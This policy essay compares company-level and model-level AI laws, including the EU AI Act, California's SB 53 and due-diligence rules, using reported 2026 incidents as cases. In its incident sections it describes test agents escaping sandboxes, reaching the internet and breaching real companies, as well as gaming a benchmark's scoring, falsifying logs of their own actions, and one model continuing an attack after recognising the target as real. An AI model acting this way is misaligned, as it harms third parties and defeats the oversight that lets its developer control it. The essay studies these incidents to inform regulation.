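A law can apply to the right company and still do little about its internal models, as the federal bill shows. The bill defines the developers it covers broadly and requires them to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But it defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, and its main sanction is to bar developers that don't comply from deploying. Kwon and Casper conclude that this sanction can't reach a system the developer keeps to itself. An explicit duty about internal use matters more than whether the law regulates companies or models, and a legislature could attach that duty to either.

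Kwon and Casper suggest basing such a duty on what a system does. It might apply when the company relies on the system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This targets the danger well, but regulators would depend on the company's own description of what the system does. A limit on how much total computation the company can use to run the system before complying would be easier to verify, though it might not track the risk. A model that summarises millions of documents could reach the limit long before one that quietly alters a few lines of security code.

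A company-level trigger does much less to prevent outdated assessments. The CSDDD's five-year interval is far longer than the usual six months under the Code, which belongs to a regime with a model trigger. To close this gap, a law has to specify when a company must repeat its assessment. Kwon and Casper mention several possible occasions, including a new dangerous capability, a new type of high-stakes task or a pattern of worrying behaviour. They also suggest continuous logs of changes and tests, which an inspector could examine later.

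The content of company-level duties would help more here than the trigger. For example, a duty to record every powerful system in use would cover every version employees make of a model. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before they deploy a system internally, limit which employees can use it, and set up two internal bodies to oversee its use. These recommendations are for companies, but a legislature could turn most of them into legal duties.

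To close the third gap, officials need to know which companies to ask and what those companies have built. A company-level trigger helps identify the companies, especially if developers have to register, as they do in New York. But a register of companies doesn't show what models they have, so the law would also need something like a confidential list of internal systems, backed by inspections or outside audits.

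Nuclear power and drug trials offer precedents for rules like this, and so do laws on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides. Stix and colleagues found that these laws include relevant controls, such as risk evaluations and limits on who may use a substance inside an organisation.

Developers have two reasonable objections to similar rules for AI. Detailed reports could expose trade secrets, particularly if someone hacked the regulator. A vague duty could also discourage useful experiments, because researchers wouldn't know which ones needed a formal assessment. Confidentiality rules and secure facilities would reduce the first problem, but governments would have to pay for them and find staff who could understand the reports. The second problem is a good reason to regulate systems that a company relies on or gives wide access, and to leave small contained experiments alone.

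The law also needs a penalty that works when there is no release to block. Kwon and Casper suggest restricting a company's external releases until its internal systems comply. A regulator could then delay a profitable public model because of an unsafe internal one, which gives it some power over nearly every large developer. This wouldn't deter a company with nothing to sell, so the law would need fines or personal liability for executives who lie about their systems in that case.

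All these penalties depend on somebody discovering the violation, and Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of that information. California's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed an internal model doing something alarming might have to rely on other laws.

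## Which duties would have covered the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers, mostly while the developers were testing how well their models could hack. The damage was far below SB 1047's threshold for critical harm. But each incident can be used to check whether each kind of law would have required the developer to prevent such an accident or only to report it.

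### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, played a smaller part and copied some private test data to a public page.

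The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR's investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope, so the account of what went wrong inside the company comes from OpenAI itself.

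According to that account, OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its public products to these tests. Its software monitored the models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding, but not during these evaluations. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't realise how significant this was. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes another alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service after the July outage and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

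Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), they involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for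 general release.

The security company Irregular supplied the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. Opus 4.7 accessed a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The internal model broke into one company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

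Anthropic admits that either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking the internet connection before testing or watching the logs during it. Anthropic found all three incidents by 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for the open connection, but less so for a model that kept attacking a system it had identified as real.

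### Other cases

Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Like Claude, the model treated its actions as within the scope of the test. Punto Informatico reports that EU commissioner Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving Meta and independent testing organisations, and that agents had attacked sites in Australia as well as in Europe and the United States.

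Two other OpenAI incidents offer a useful comparison. In May, the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki and spent two months passing messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered the activity and that nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had found that the company's leadership knew weeks earlier.

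### What regulators have said so far

The European Commission has given at least two accounts of when the AI Act applies to a model under test. In September it told Soares that the Act's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large pre-training run. In October a Commission official ruled out applying the Act during testing, before any escape, but thought that in the Hugging Face case a model had escaped and affected the EU market.

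If the duties begin with pre-training, a developer must contain its tests from the start. If they begin only when a model escapes, the developer has no duty under the Act to prevent the escape, and the Commission can do little more than require a report and repairs. Applying the duties from pre-training only to models intended for release would reconcile the two positions, but it would leave out the model that was mainly responsible.

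The research exemption in Article 2(8) is the main obstacle for the Commission. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the exemption covers testing before release. Hardwareluxx notes that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines these as trials of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits the incident poorly because, although the agents escaped and attacked a real company, OpenAI intended the test to stay inside a sandbox.

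The exemption is much less of an obstacle if the model was already public. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU by July, Article 55 probably applied to Sol's part in the attack, even though Sol was being tested at the time. The same reasoning would apply to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, depending on when each test took place. The result is slightly absurd, because OpenAI might have had a duty to report what Sol did but not the larger attack by the internal model.

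The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report the RubyGems incident, which Soares says the Act required it to do. That suggests the Commission thinks the reporting duty can cover accidents during testing. OpenAI did file a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must state precisely what measures a company plans to take.

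On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic new questions about specific incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many had occurred, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned about cases from the press. She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. She described requests for information as the usual first step and said that formal investigations were possible, but she did not announce that any company had broken the law.

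It's also unclear whether the Commission could fine anyone for the July breach, which happened before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. It would have an easier case against a company that withheld information or failed to fix a continuing problem after that date. Bans were not under discussion in Brussels in October, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*. A recall would have achieved little, because the internal model wasn't on the market and OpenAI had already locked away its weights.

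The Next Web reports that 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. These steps may uncover more facts, but neither is a finding that OpenAI broke an AI law.

### How each law would have applied

No authority has ruled on most of these questions, so the entries below are inferences from the laws and from the facts the companies have published. The last column assumes that the CSDDD's duties had already begun and that the developer was large enough to be covered.

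| Incident | AI Act | SB 53 | CSDDD, hypothetically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: internal model | Disputed; on the official's reading, a report but no duty to prevent the escape | Follow the company's own safety framework; arguably a report within 15 days | Prevent harm to people's listed rights; no prompt report |
| Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol | If already released in the EU, probably both mitigation and a report | As above, but with less reason for a report | As above |
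| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | As for Sol if the test came after release; otherwise disputed | Follow the framework; probably no report | Prevent such harm, including by checking on Irregular |
| Anthropic: internal model | Disputed, and perhaps only if the breach affected the EU | Follow the framework; probably no report | As above |
| Google: Gemini | Depends on release and on effects in the EU | Follow the framework; probably no report | Prevent harm to listed rights |
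| Meta's incidents | Depends on release and on effects in the EU | Depends on the model and on the company's framework | Prevent harm to listed rights |
| Sites in Australia | For an unreleased model, probably nothing unless the EU was affected | Depends on the developer | The same duty as in Europe |
| OpenAI: German wiki | OpenAI filed a report, but its exact legal basis is unclear | Probably no report | Probably nothing, if nobody's rights suffered |

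The AI Act's duties fit the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well. The Code lists both loss of control and offensive hacking as risks, and all three developers had signed it. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would have fallen on 25 July for OpenAI, if the five days ran from when the company connected its agents with the attack. For Anthropic it would have fallen on 29 July, a day before the public announcement. Either company could have reported to the AI Office privately before then. The main doubt is whether the Act covered the models at the time.

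California's SB 53 is the easiest of the three laws to apply because it was already in force and has duties that don't depend on a release. A large developer has to follow its published safety framework, including any commitments about internal use. This duty could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had promised to monitor every hacking test. But the duty covers only what the company has promised, and the company can dispute what that was. In February the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

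SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, which it defines in four parts. Three of the parts don't fit the 2026 incidents. Two cover theft of a model's weights and loss of control, but only if somebody dies or is injured. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth part is more likely to apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that the agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, so a state official could argue that the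 exclusion for tests doesn't apply and that OpenAI owed California a report. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system, and that small falsifications don't show a catastrophic risk.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He was speaking about the wiki, and he is probably right about that. Anthropic's incidents don't fit the definition well either, since its models mostly believed they were doing what Anthropic had asked. There is a stronger case that the laws cover the Hugging Face incident than his remark suggests, but a law this open to argument is a poor way to get warning of incidents.

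A due diligence law would cover the tests as part of the developer's own operations, wherever the victim was. OpenAI would arguably have needed to do a new assessment after what its staff saw in late May. But some of the harms might fall outside the law. The CSDDD's annex protects people's privacy, so access to private data about individuals could count, while stolen company credentials or copied test answers probably wouldn't. The directive also doesn't require anything like an incident report, so a company could wait for its annual statement before telling the public anything.

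The directive has an advantage when a contractor is involved. Irregular provided a service that went into developing Anthropic's models, so it would probably be part of Anthropic's chain of activities, where Anthropic would have had to check for harm. The AI Act and SB 53 place their main duties on the developer, and those duties don't cover a company that only tests other people's models. This matters less if the developer remains fully responsible for its contractors, but neither law spells out how the developer should supervise them.

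### Failures of company practice?

The incidents are some of the best evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating companies. No test of OpenAI's internal model could have revealed that a warning from late May wouldn't reach the right people, or that on-call staff would let an evaluation continue after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has since promised clearer organisational rules about when staff must raise a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

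The failure in Anthropic's case was even more ordinary, since two companies misunderstood each other about an internet connection and neither checked. A more cautious model would have done less damage, but no evaluation of Claude would have revealed the mistake in the test environment.

Yet both companies had already accepted some company-level duties by signing the Code, including commitments about responsibility and risk culture, and these didn't prevent the incidents. This isn't strong evidence against binding duties, because the commitments were voluntary and the Commission couldn't enforce the Act at the time. But it does suggest that a general promise to manage risk well is a weak substitute for an instruction to monitor every hacking test.

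### Would stricter rules on testing have been enough?

A law could have given that instruction without regulating the company in general. It might have required developers to isolate any test of a dangerous model from the internet, confirm the isolation before starting, monitor the agents throughout, and stop after a breach until someone independent of the test approved a restart. The economists at the Bank for International Settlements would probably call this an activity-based rule.

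OpenAI has responded by requiring monitoring of all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The rule applies based on a model's capability, even if OpenAI never releases the model. A legislature could write the same requirement into law.

Such a rule would very probably have worked for Anthropic, because a simple check would have found the open connection. It is less certain that it would have worked for OpenAI. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But it improved its monitors with hindsight from the investigation, so this estimate is probably too favourable. Küsters doubts that monitoring offers much practical protection, because detecting bad behaviour in one record is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions of them. Staff would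 also have had to respond to the alert, and they had let the evaluation continue after the June alert.

Better test design might have removed much of the agents' incentive to cheat. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some of these tasks were impossible. A model that could stop and report a broken task would have had less reason to look for another way to pass.

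The models' own tendencies also mattered, which supports model-level rules. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. A required check for this tendency before the hacking test might have found it. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it recognised a real target and its oldest did not, although Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents.

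But model-level law also creates some of this danger. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, which often means switching off the safeguards that protect the public. More testing of this kind creates more opportunities for harm, so a legislature that requires it should also regulate how developers and their contractors do it.

A shutdown requirement would have been of limited help, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents but noticed the attack too late. After the attack, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. The Next Web reports that it would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off models costing at least $100 million to train. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, the day its security alert led to an investigation, but the agents had already entered and left Hugging Face's systems by then.

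Reporting duties have the same weakness, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. A law could also require developers to search old test records at regular intervals. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days of starting to look, and the earliest had gone unnoticed since April.

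## Do company-level duties change how companies behave?

Supporters of company-level law expect binding duties to work better than the voluntary promises about risk culture that OpenAI and Anthropic had made before the 2026 incidents. They argue that managers have a reason to look for trouble early if the law makes a company write down its main dangers, put a named person in charge of each one and answer to outsiders when its controls fail. The person in charge will ask for staff and a budget because she would be held responsible for a failure. They also expect the culture to change eventually, as employees notice that people who raise concerns are listened to.

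*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how such rules work for chemical accidents. Responsible Care, an American trade association's programme, requires plant managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and tell the surrounding community about the risks. The programme doesn't prescribe safety technology or set a level of safety that plants must reach. A section of the US Clean Air Act also works by changing how chemical companies manage themselves.

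Sceptics expect a company with company-level duties to hire consultants, produce a polished plan, appoint an officer with no authority and carry on as before. Supporters also expect companies to produce plans, so counting plans can't settle the argument, and the useful studies measure something else.

### Pollution plans and airline safety

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals, which required factories to review their production processes and develop their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states to study just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the rules cut the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste in the first place.

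This is evidence against the sceptics because Bennear measured pollution rather than plans. A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also found strong evidence that pollution prevention programmes affected toxic releases. Both studies are limited because states chose whether to adopt the rules, and a state that did so may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. The plants also report their own releases to the federal government, and according to the working-paper version of the second study, a change in reported releases depends partly on whether regulators can check the reports.

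Pollution may also be an unusually favourable case, because a compulsory review can reveal savings that managers had overlooked. A factory that wastes less solvent, for example, can buy less of it. An AI developer that looks hard for dangers is more likely to find reasons to spend money or delay a release.

Aviation is a closer parallel because its disasters are rare. Under a safety management system, an airline must make a senior executive accountable for safety, look for hazards, check whether its controls work and encourage staff to report problems. The United States has required its scheduled airlines to have one since 2018. Airliners crash so seldom that comparing accident rates before and after adoption provides very little evidence of whether the systems work, so evaluations mostly rely on surveys, audits and staff reports.

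After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported that Boeing's written procedures followed the international framework for safety management systems. But the panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture, and many employees could not explain what Boeing's safety management system was for. One company's experience can't prove that these systems fail in general, but it does make it hard to treat good documents as evidence of a good safety culture.

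### What the French and German laws changed

France's Duty of Vigilance Law of 2017 is similar to the CSDDD but older. *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster, 2026) explains that the law covers French corporations with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. These companies must publish a yearly plan for dealing with risks to human rights, health and safety, and the environment, including risks in their supply chains. Anyone harmed by a company's failure to comply can sue it.

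Researchers have tried to measure the law's effects with ESG scores, which rate a company's environmental, social and governance performance for investors. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues found that the scores of covered companies fell relative to those of other French companies. *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* (Lafarre and Rombouts, 2026) reports an improvement.

| | Lafarre and Rombouts | Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues |
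|---|---|---|
| Compared covered companies with | Similar companies outside the law, from Europe or worldwide | French listed companies too small for the law |
| Main measure | Human rights score | Overall ESG score, then its parts |
| Result | Scores rose, especially for companies that started low | Overall scores 12–16% lower |
| Main weakness | Small samples and unreliable ratings | The two groups were already on different trends |

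In the first version of their analysis, Lafarre and Rombouts matched 64 covered companies with similar ones elsewhere. Among the 24 that had started with below-average human rights scores, the law appeared to raise scores by more than 12 points out of 100 in 2018. The later paper, with revised data, still found significant improvements, but concluded that they were "perhaps more likely" to reflect better procedures, disclosure and internal risk management than a reduction in harm.

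The negative result is harder to interpret. Scores fell mainly on social issues and human rights, where the law gave companies new reasons to fear lawsuits, and not on governance or emissions. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues suggest that companies may have stopped tailoring their policies to the rating agencies' methods and started working on their legal risks. Alternatively, the compulsory plans may have revealed existing problems. Under either explanation, companies' conduct could have stayed the same or even improved while their scores fell.

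Companies' scores usually start low when an agency first rates them, then rise. If smaller companies entered the ratings later, they may simply have been catching up. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues adjust for the different trends and for uneven coverage, but only 59 companies had scores for the whole period from 2010 to 2023, so the results depend heavily on those adjustments.

Neither study measures worker injuries or river pollution. The only physical quantity Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues examined was carbon dioxide emissions, which did not change significantly, though the law gave companies little new reason to cut them. They also found no significant effect on financial performance. Reinsberg and Steinert (2025) studied 11,504 French firms in *The French duty of vigilance law* and likewise found no evidence of the damage to profits that critics had predicted. These financial results are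 reassuring about the law's cost, but they are also what one would expect if companies had changed very little.

SKEMA Publika's *The 2017 French Duty of Vigilance Law* draws on interviews with executives, general secretaries and compliance directors at 20 companies. It reports that the companies set up or strengthened governance structures, often rather late, and did so more because of growing regulatory pressure from Europe than because of the French law itself. The interviewees know the procedures well but have some reason to describe them favourably.

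French courts have been willing to make a company improve its plan, but more reluctant to tell it which measures to take. A Paris tribunal ordered La Poste, the postal group, to improve its risk map, its checks on subcontractors and its system for raising alerts, but refused to order particular measures against illegal work. In June 2025 an appeal court agreed that the company's 2021 plan had been inadequate and held that measures must be specific and tailored to a company's activities, according to Global Rights Compliance's *Eight Years of the Duty of Vigilance Law*.

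Victims have had less success. Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) describes a case about 132 unionised workers whom a Turkish subsidiary of the cosmetics group Rocher dismissed in 2018. The court awarded damages eight years later, in March 2026, and the amounts were very small. New lawsuits are also rare. De Gaulle Fleurance's *Duty of vigilance* (2026) counts two in 2025 and none in 2024. The firm says companies may have improved, but victims may also have decided that suing isn't worth the trouble.

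### Germany's reports, and who found the violations

Germany tried a voluntary plan first. According to the Bundestag (2025), only a small share of companies met its requirements, and the government then began work on the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, which took effect in 2023.

UN Global Compact Netzwerk Deutschland's *Ein sorgfältiger Blick auf die Sorgfalt* (2026) summarises a study of all 313 publicly available reports by 254 companies from the first reporting period. Between 97% and 98% reported having the required risk management systems, policy statements and complaints procedures. Under the voluntary plan in 2020, only 13% to 17% had met basic requirements. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because nobody independently verified the later reports. But the gap is so wide that the law very probably caused many companies to build systems they would not otherwise have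 had.

Almost half of the companies (47%) reported no risks in their own business. Only 74 companies reported finding a violation. No company discovered a violation at an indirect supplier through its internal processes alone, and of the 33 companies that disclosed such violations, 27 had received complaints beforehand. This is partly because a company's fuller legal duties towards an indirect supplier begin only when it has solid information about a problem. Still, outsiders seem to have detected most of these violations.

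Companies also described 75% of the incidents in their own business as fully resolved, compared with 57% at direct suppliers and 11% at indirect ones. If that pattern holds for AI, company-level duties should do more to improve a developer's own testing and security than to change how outsiders use its models.

The campaign groups Germanwatch and Misereor are more hopeful in *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz* (2026). They argue that workers around the world use the German law to demand their rights, and that many companies are systematically examining the human rights effects of their business for the first time. Their examples show how a complaint can lead to change, but not how often it does, because the groups chose them to support their case.

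Import records show how companies behave without relying on the companies' own reports. In June 2020 a newspaper revealed a leaked plan to apply the future law to companies with at least 500 employees. In *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains*, Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues (2025) compared companies just above that size with companies just below it. Within six months, the larger ones had cut the average value of the products they imported from high-risk sectors by up to 23%. In the updated version, Keilbach, Koetter and colleagues (2026) express the effect as a fall of 3.5 percentage points in the likelihood of buying a product from such a sector. Companies with many alternative suppliers and higher profits reacted most.

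So companies respond quickly to the prospect of company-level duties, but they seem to have dropped risky suppliers rather than helped them improve. The researchers measured only what companies did when they *expected* a law, and the final version had a higher size threshold. The earlier paper also found no clear change in the average company's overall imports. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan report in *Data-based results on the effects of the German Supply Chain Act* that clothing imports from countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan fell by more than 20% after the law was introduced. They work at an institute close to German employers, and the fall alone doesn't show that the law caused it.

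An AI developer might react in the same way. It could abandon a dangerous project, which may be what legislators wanted, or hand the project to a partner that the law doesn't cover. Its own record would look better in both cases, but handing over the project wouldn't reduce the risk of a catastrophe that could spread worldwide.

### Can a regulator certify the company instead of the product?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once tried something close to replacing product regulation with company regulation. Its rules for medical devices dated from 1976, and software for diagnosing or treating patients changes much faster than devices such as hip implants. In July 2017 the agency started a "precertification" pilot, in which it would appraise a company's culture of quality and its record of building and monitoring software. A company that did well could then get a shorter review of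 each product.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains how the agency tested the idea. The FDA visited companies or interviewed them remotely, speaking to engineers, clinical staff, customer service and human resources. It then prepared mock applications that combined its appraisal of the company with a streamlined product review, and checked whether they gave enough information for a decision. Every real product still went through the normal process, so the pilot didn't expose patients to extra risk.

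The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot ended in September 2022, mainly for legal and practical reasons. It had only nine participants because American law requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more. The FDA could use only one of its approval routes, so few products were available to test. It also couldn't require participants to provide extra information, and what they volunteered was hard to compare. The FDA concluded that the approach wasn't practical without new powers from Congress. At least one outside expert had warned about this from the start, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

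Some of the FDA's lessons would apply even if Congress had given it every power it wanted. The agency hadn't fixed its criteria in advance, so its first appraisals were too vague to support decisions. Reviewers who hadn't taken part in an appraisal found that short summaries of it raised more questions than they answered. The agency also found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and that these reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk products. It wasn't even ready to identify low-risk products for which appraising the company would be enough.

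The pilot counts against letting a well-run developer skip model tests, because a frontier model is novel and high-risk almost by definition. It provides some support for combining company appraisals with model tests. The FDA thought a good appraisal could cover what a company's products have in common, so that reviews of individual products could be shorter and cover only what is specific to each. The pilot did not show whether appraisals make companies behave better, because all nine companies had volunteered and there was no comparison group.

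### Safety frameworks under competition

AI developers began writing safety frameworks before any law required them, so there are a few years of experience with company-level promises that nobody could enforce. Goemans and colleagues note that these frameworks concentrate on assessing and reducing risks before deployment. That is also when a competitor's launch puts the most pressure on a developer.

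Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, one of the most demanding promises in the industry. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

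The argument has some merit, and a developer could hold it sincerely. But it could also justify breaking almost any burdensome promise, since there is nearly always a less careful competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework already had a similar provision, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any such change.

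*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. The paper doesn't describe the individual cases, and ARI wants a federal law. Anthropic's change was clearly a retreat, but whether a particular release got around a promise is often a matter of interpretation.

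A binding law would answer Anthropic's argument better than a stronger promise, because it would also restrain the competitors it covers. California's SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. There is still little evidence about compliance. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex only because SB 53 had turned a published promise into a legal duty. But OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, which suggests that developers may respond to such laws by making vaguer promises, since these are harder to break.

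French law creates the opposite incentive, which is to write specific plans. La Poste lost because its plan wasn't specific enough. The incentives differ because a French court can judge whether a plan is adequate, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to do what its plan said.

A minimum standard can also lead companies that exceed it to do less. India required large companies to spend at least 2% of their profits on social causes, or explain why they hadn't. According to research that Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues review, companies that had spent less than 2% increased their spending, but those that had spent more cut back towards it. AI developers that now do more for safety than they have to could likewise cut back towards a legal minimum. A vaguer standard such as the French one partly avoids this, because nobody knows exactly where the minimum is.

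### What would an outside check look at?

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* separates two questions for an outside examiner: whether a developer follows its own framework, and whether that framework is good enough. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help with the first question but keep the second for the government, because answering it amounts to making a decision about public policy.

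Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. The audits should make it much harder for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. They may do less about a weak framework, because a developer that promises little could pass every year. ARI argues that no American law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risk, so an auditor will have little to measure the framework against.

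The audits also require independent auditors, but ARI sees no healthy market of them today and doubts that one will necessarily emerge. An auditor that depends on a few rich clients may hesitate to annoy any of them, especially if the client can choose another firm next year. ARI proposes that the government do all the examinations at first. Later, each developer would choose one private examiner for each type of risk, and the government would assign a second. Disagreements between the two would be informative, and the government would keep doing some examinations to maintain its staff's skills.

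In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, which is more intrusive than a yearly audit. An evaluator who is there every day could see whether an engineer's warning reaches anyone who can stop a test, which an auditor reading a policy months later would probably miss. But the pledges are voluntary, and the last few years give little reason to rely on a voluntary pledge once keeping it becomes expensive. An evaluator who works beside the staff for a year may also come to share their views.

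The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has similar elements and the same weakness. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes described it as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, and for now a signatory that hired a friendly auditor would still meet its commitment. The accord could still prepare companies for a later law, since they would already have the committee and the auditor.

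What examiners look at may matter as much as who pays them. The FDA found data on how well a company's processes worked more informative than the written procedures. It collected 250 indicators and metrics, in categories such as defects, complaints, security and rollbacks (withdrawing an update that has gone wrong). It also distinguished levels of maturity. A company at the lowest level could show that it followed its written process, while one at a higher level could point to specific occasions when it had changed the process or the product because of the data.

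An examiner could use that test on an AI developer. She could pick 50 monitoring alerts from the past year and find out who read each one, how long it took and whether anybody stopped the run, rather than asking for the monitoring policy. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, after which staff let the evaluation continue, is the sort of event she would find. She could also ask for an example of a release that the safety team had delayed, and of an experiment that it had tried to stop but couldn't. If the safety process had never changed a decision, the developer might have been very lucky, but more probably the process would be for show.

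These checks would work best alongside tests of the models. ARI points out that testing a model can reveal that it has crossed a dangerous threshold without the company reacting, and that inspecting the company can reveal that nobody ran the tests.

### From frequent harms to rare catastrophes

Bennear could study toxic releases because thousands of factories produce them every year, but AI catastrophes will be too rare to study that way. Suppose that five developers each have a 1% chance of causing one in any year, and that a new law halves the risk. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 61% without the law and 78% with it. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence that the law worked, so a regulator would have to judge it by something that happens more often.

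Near misses are the obvious thing to measure, and aviation relies on them heavily. For AI, they could include models that leave a test environment, thefts of weights that security staff stop in time, and alerts that nobody follows up. But a company with a better safety culture may report more of them, so a rise in reported incidents after a new law could mean more danger or more honesty. Random checks of the underlying records would help distinguish the two. Nobody knows how closely small incidents predict an AI catastrophe, and a developer might stop every minor escape but still miss a model that hides its intentions well.

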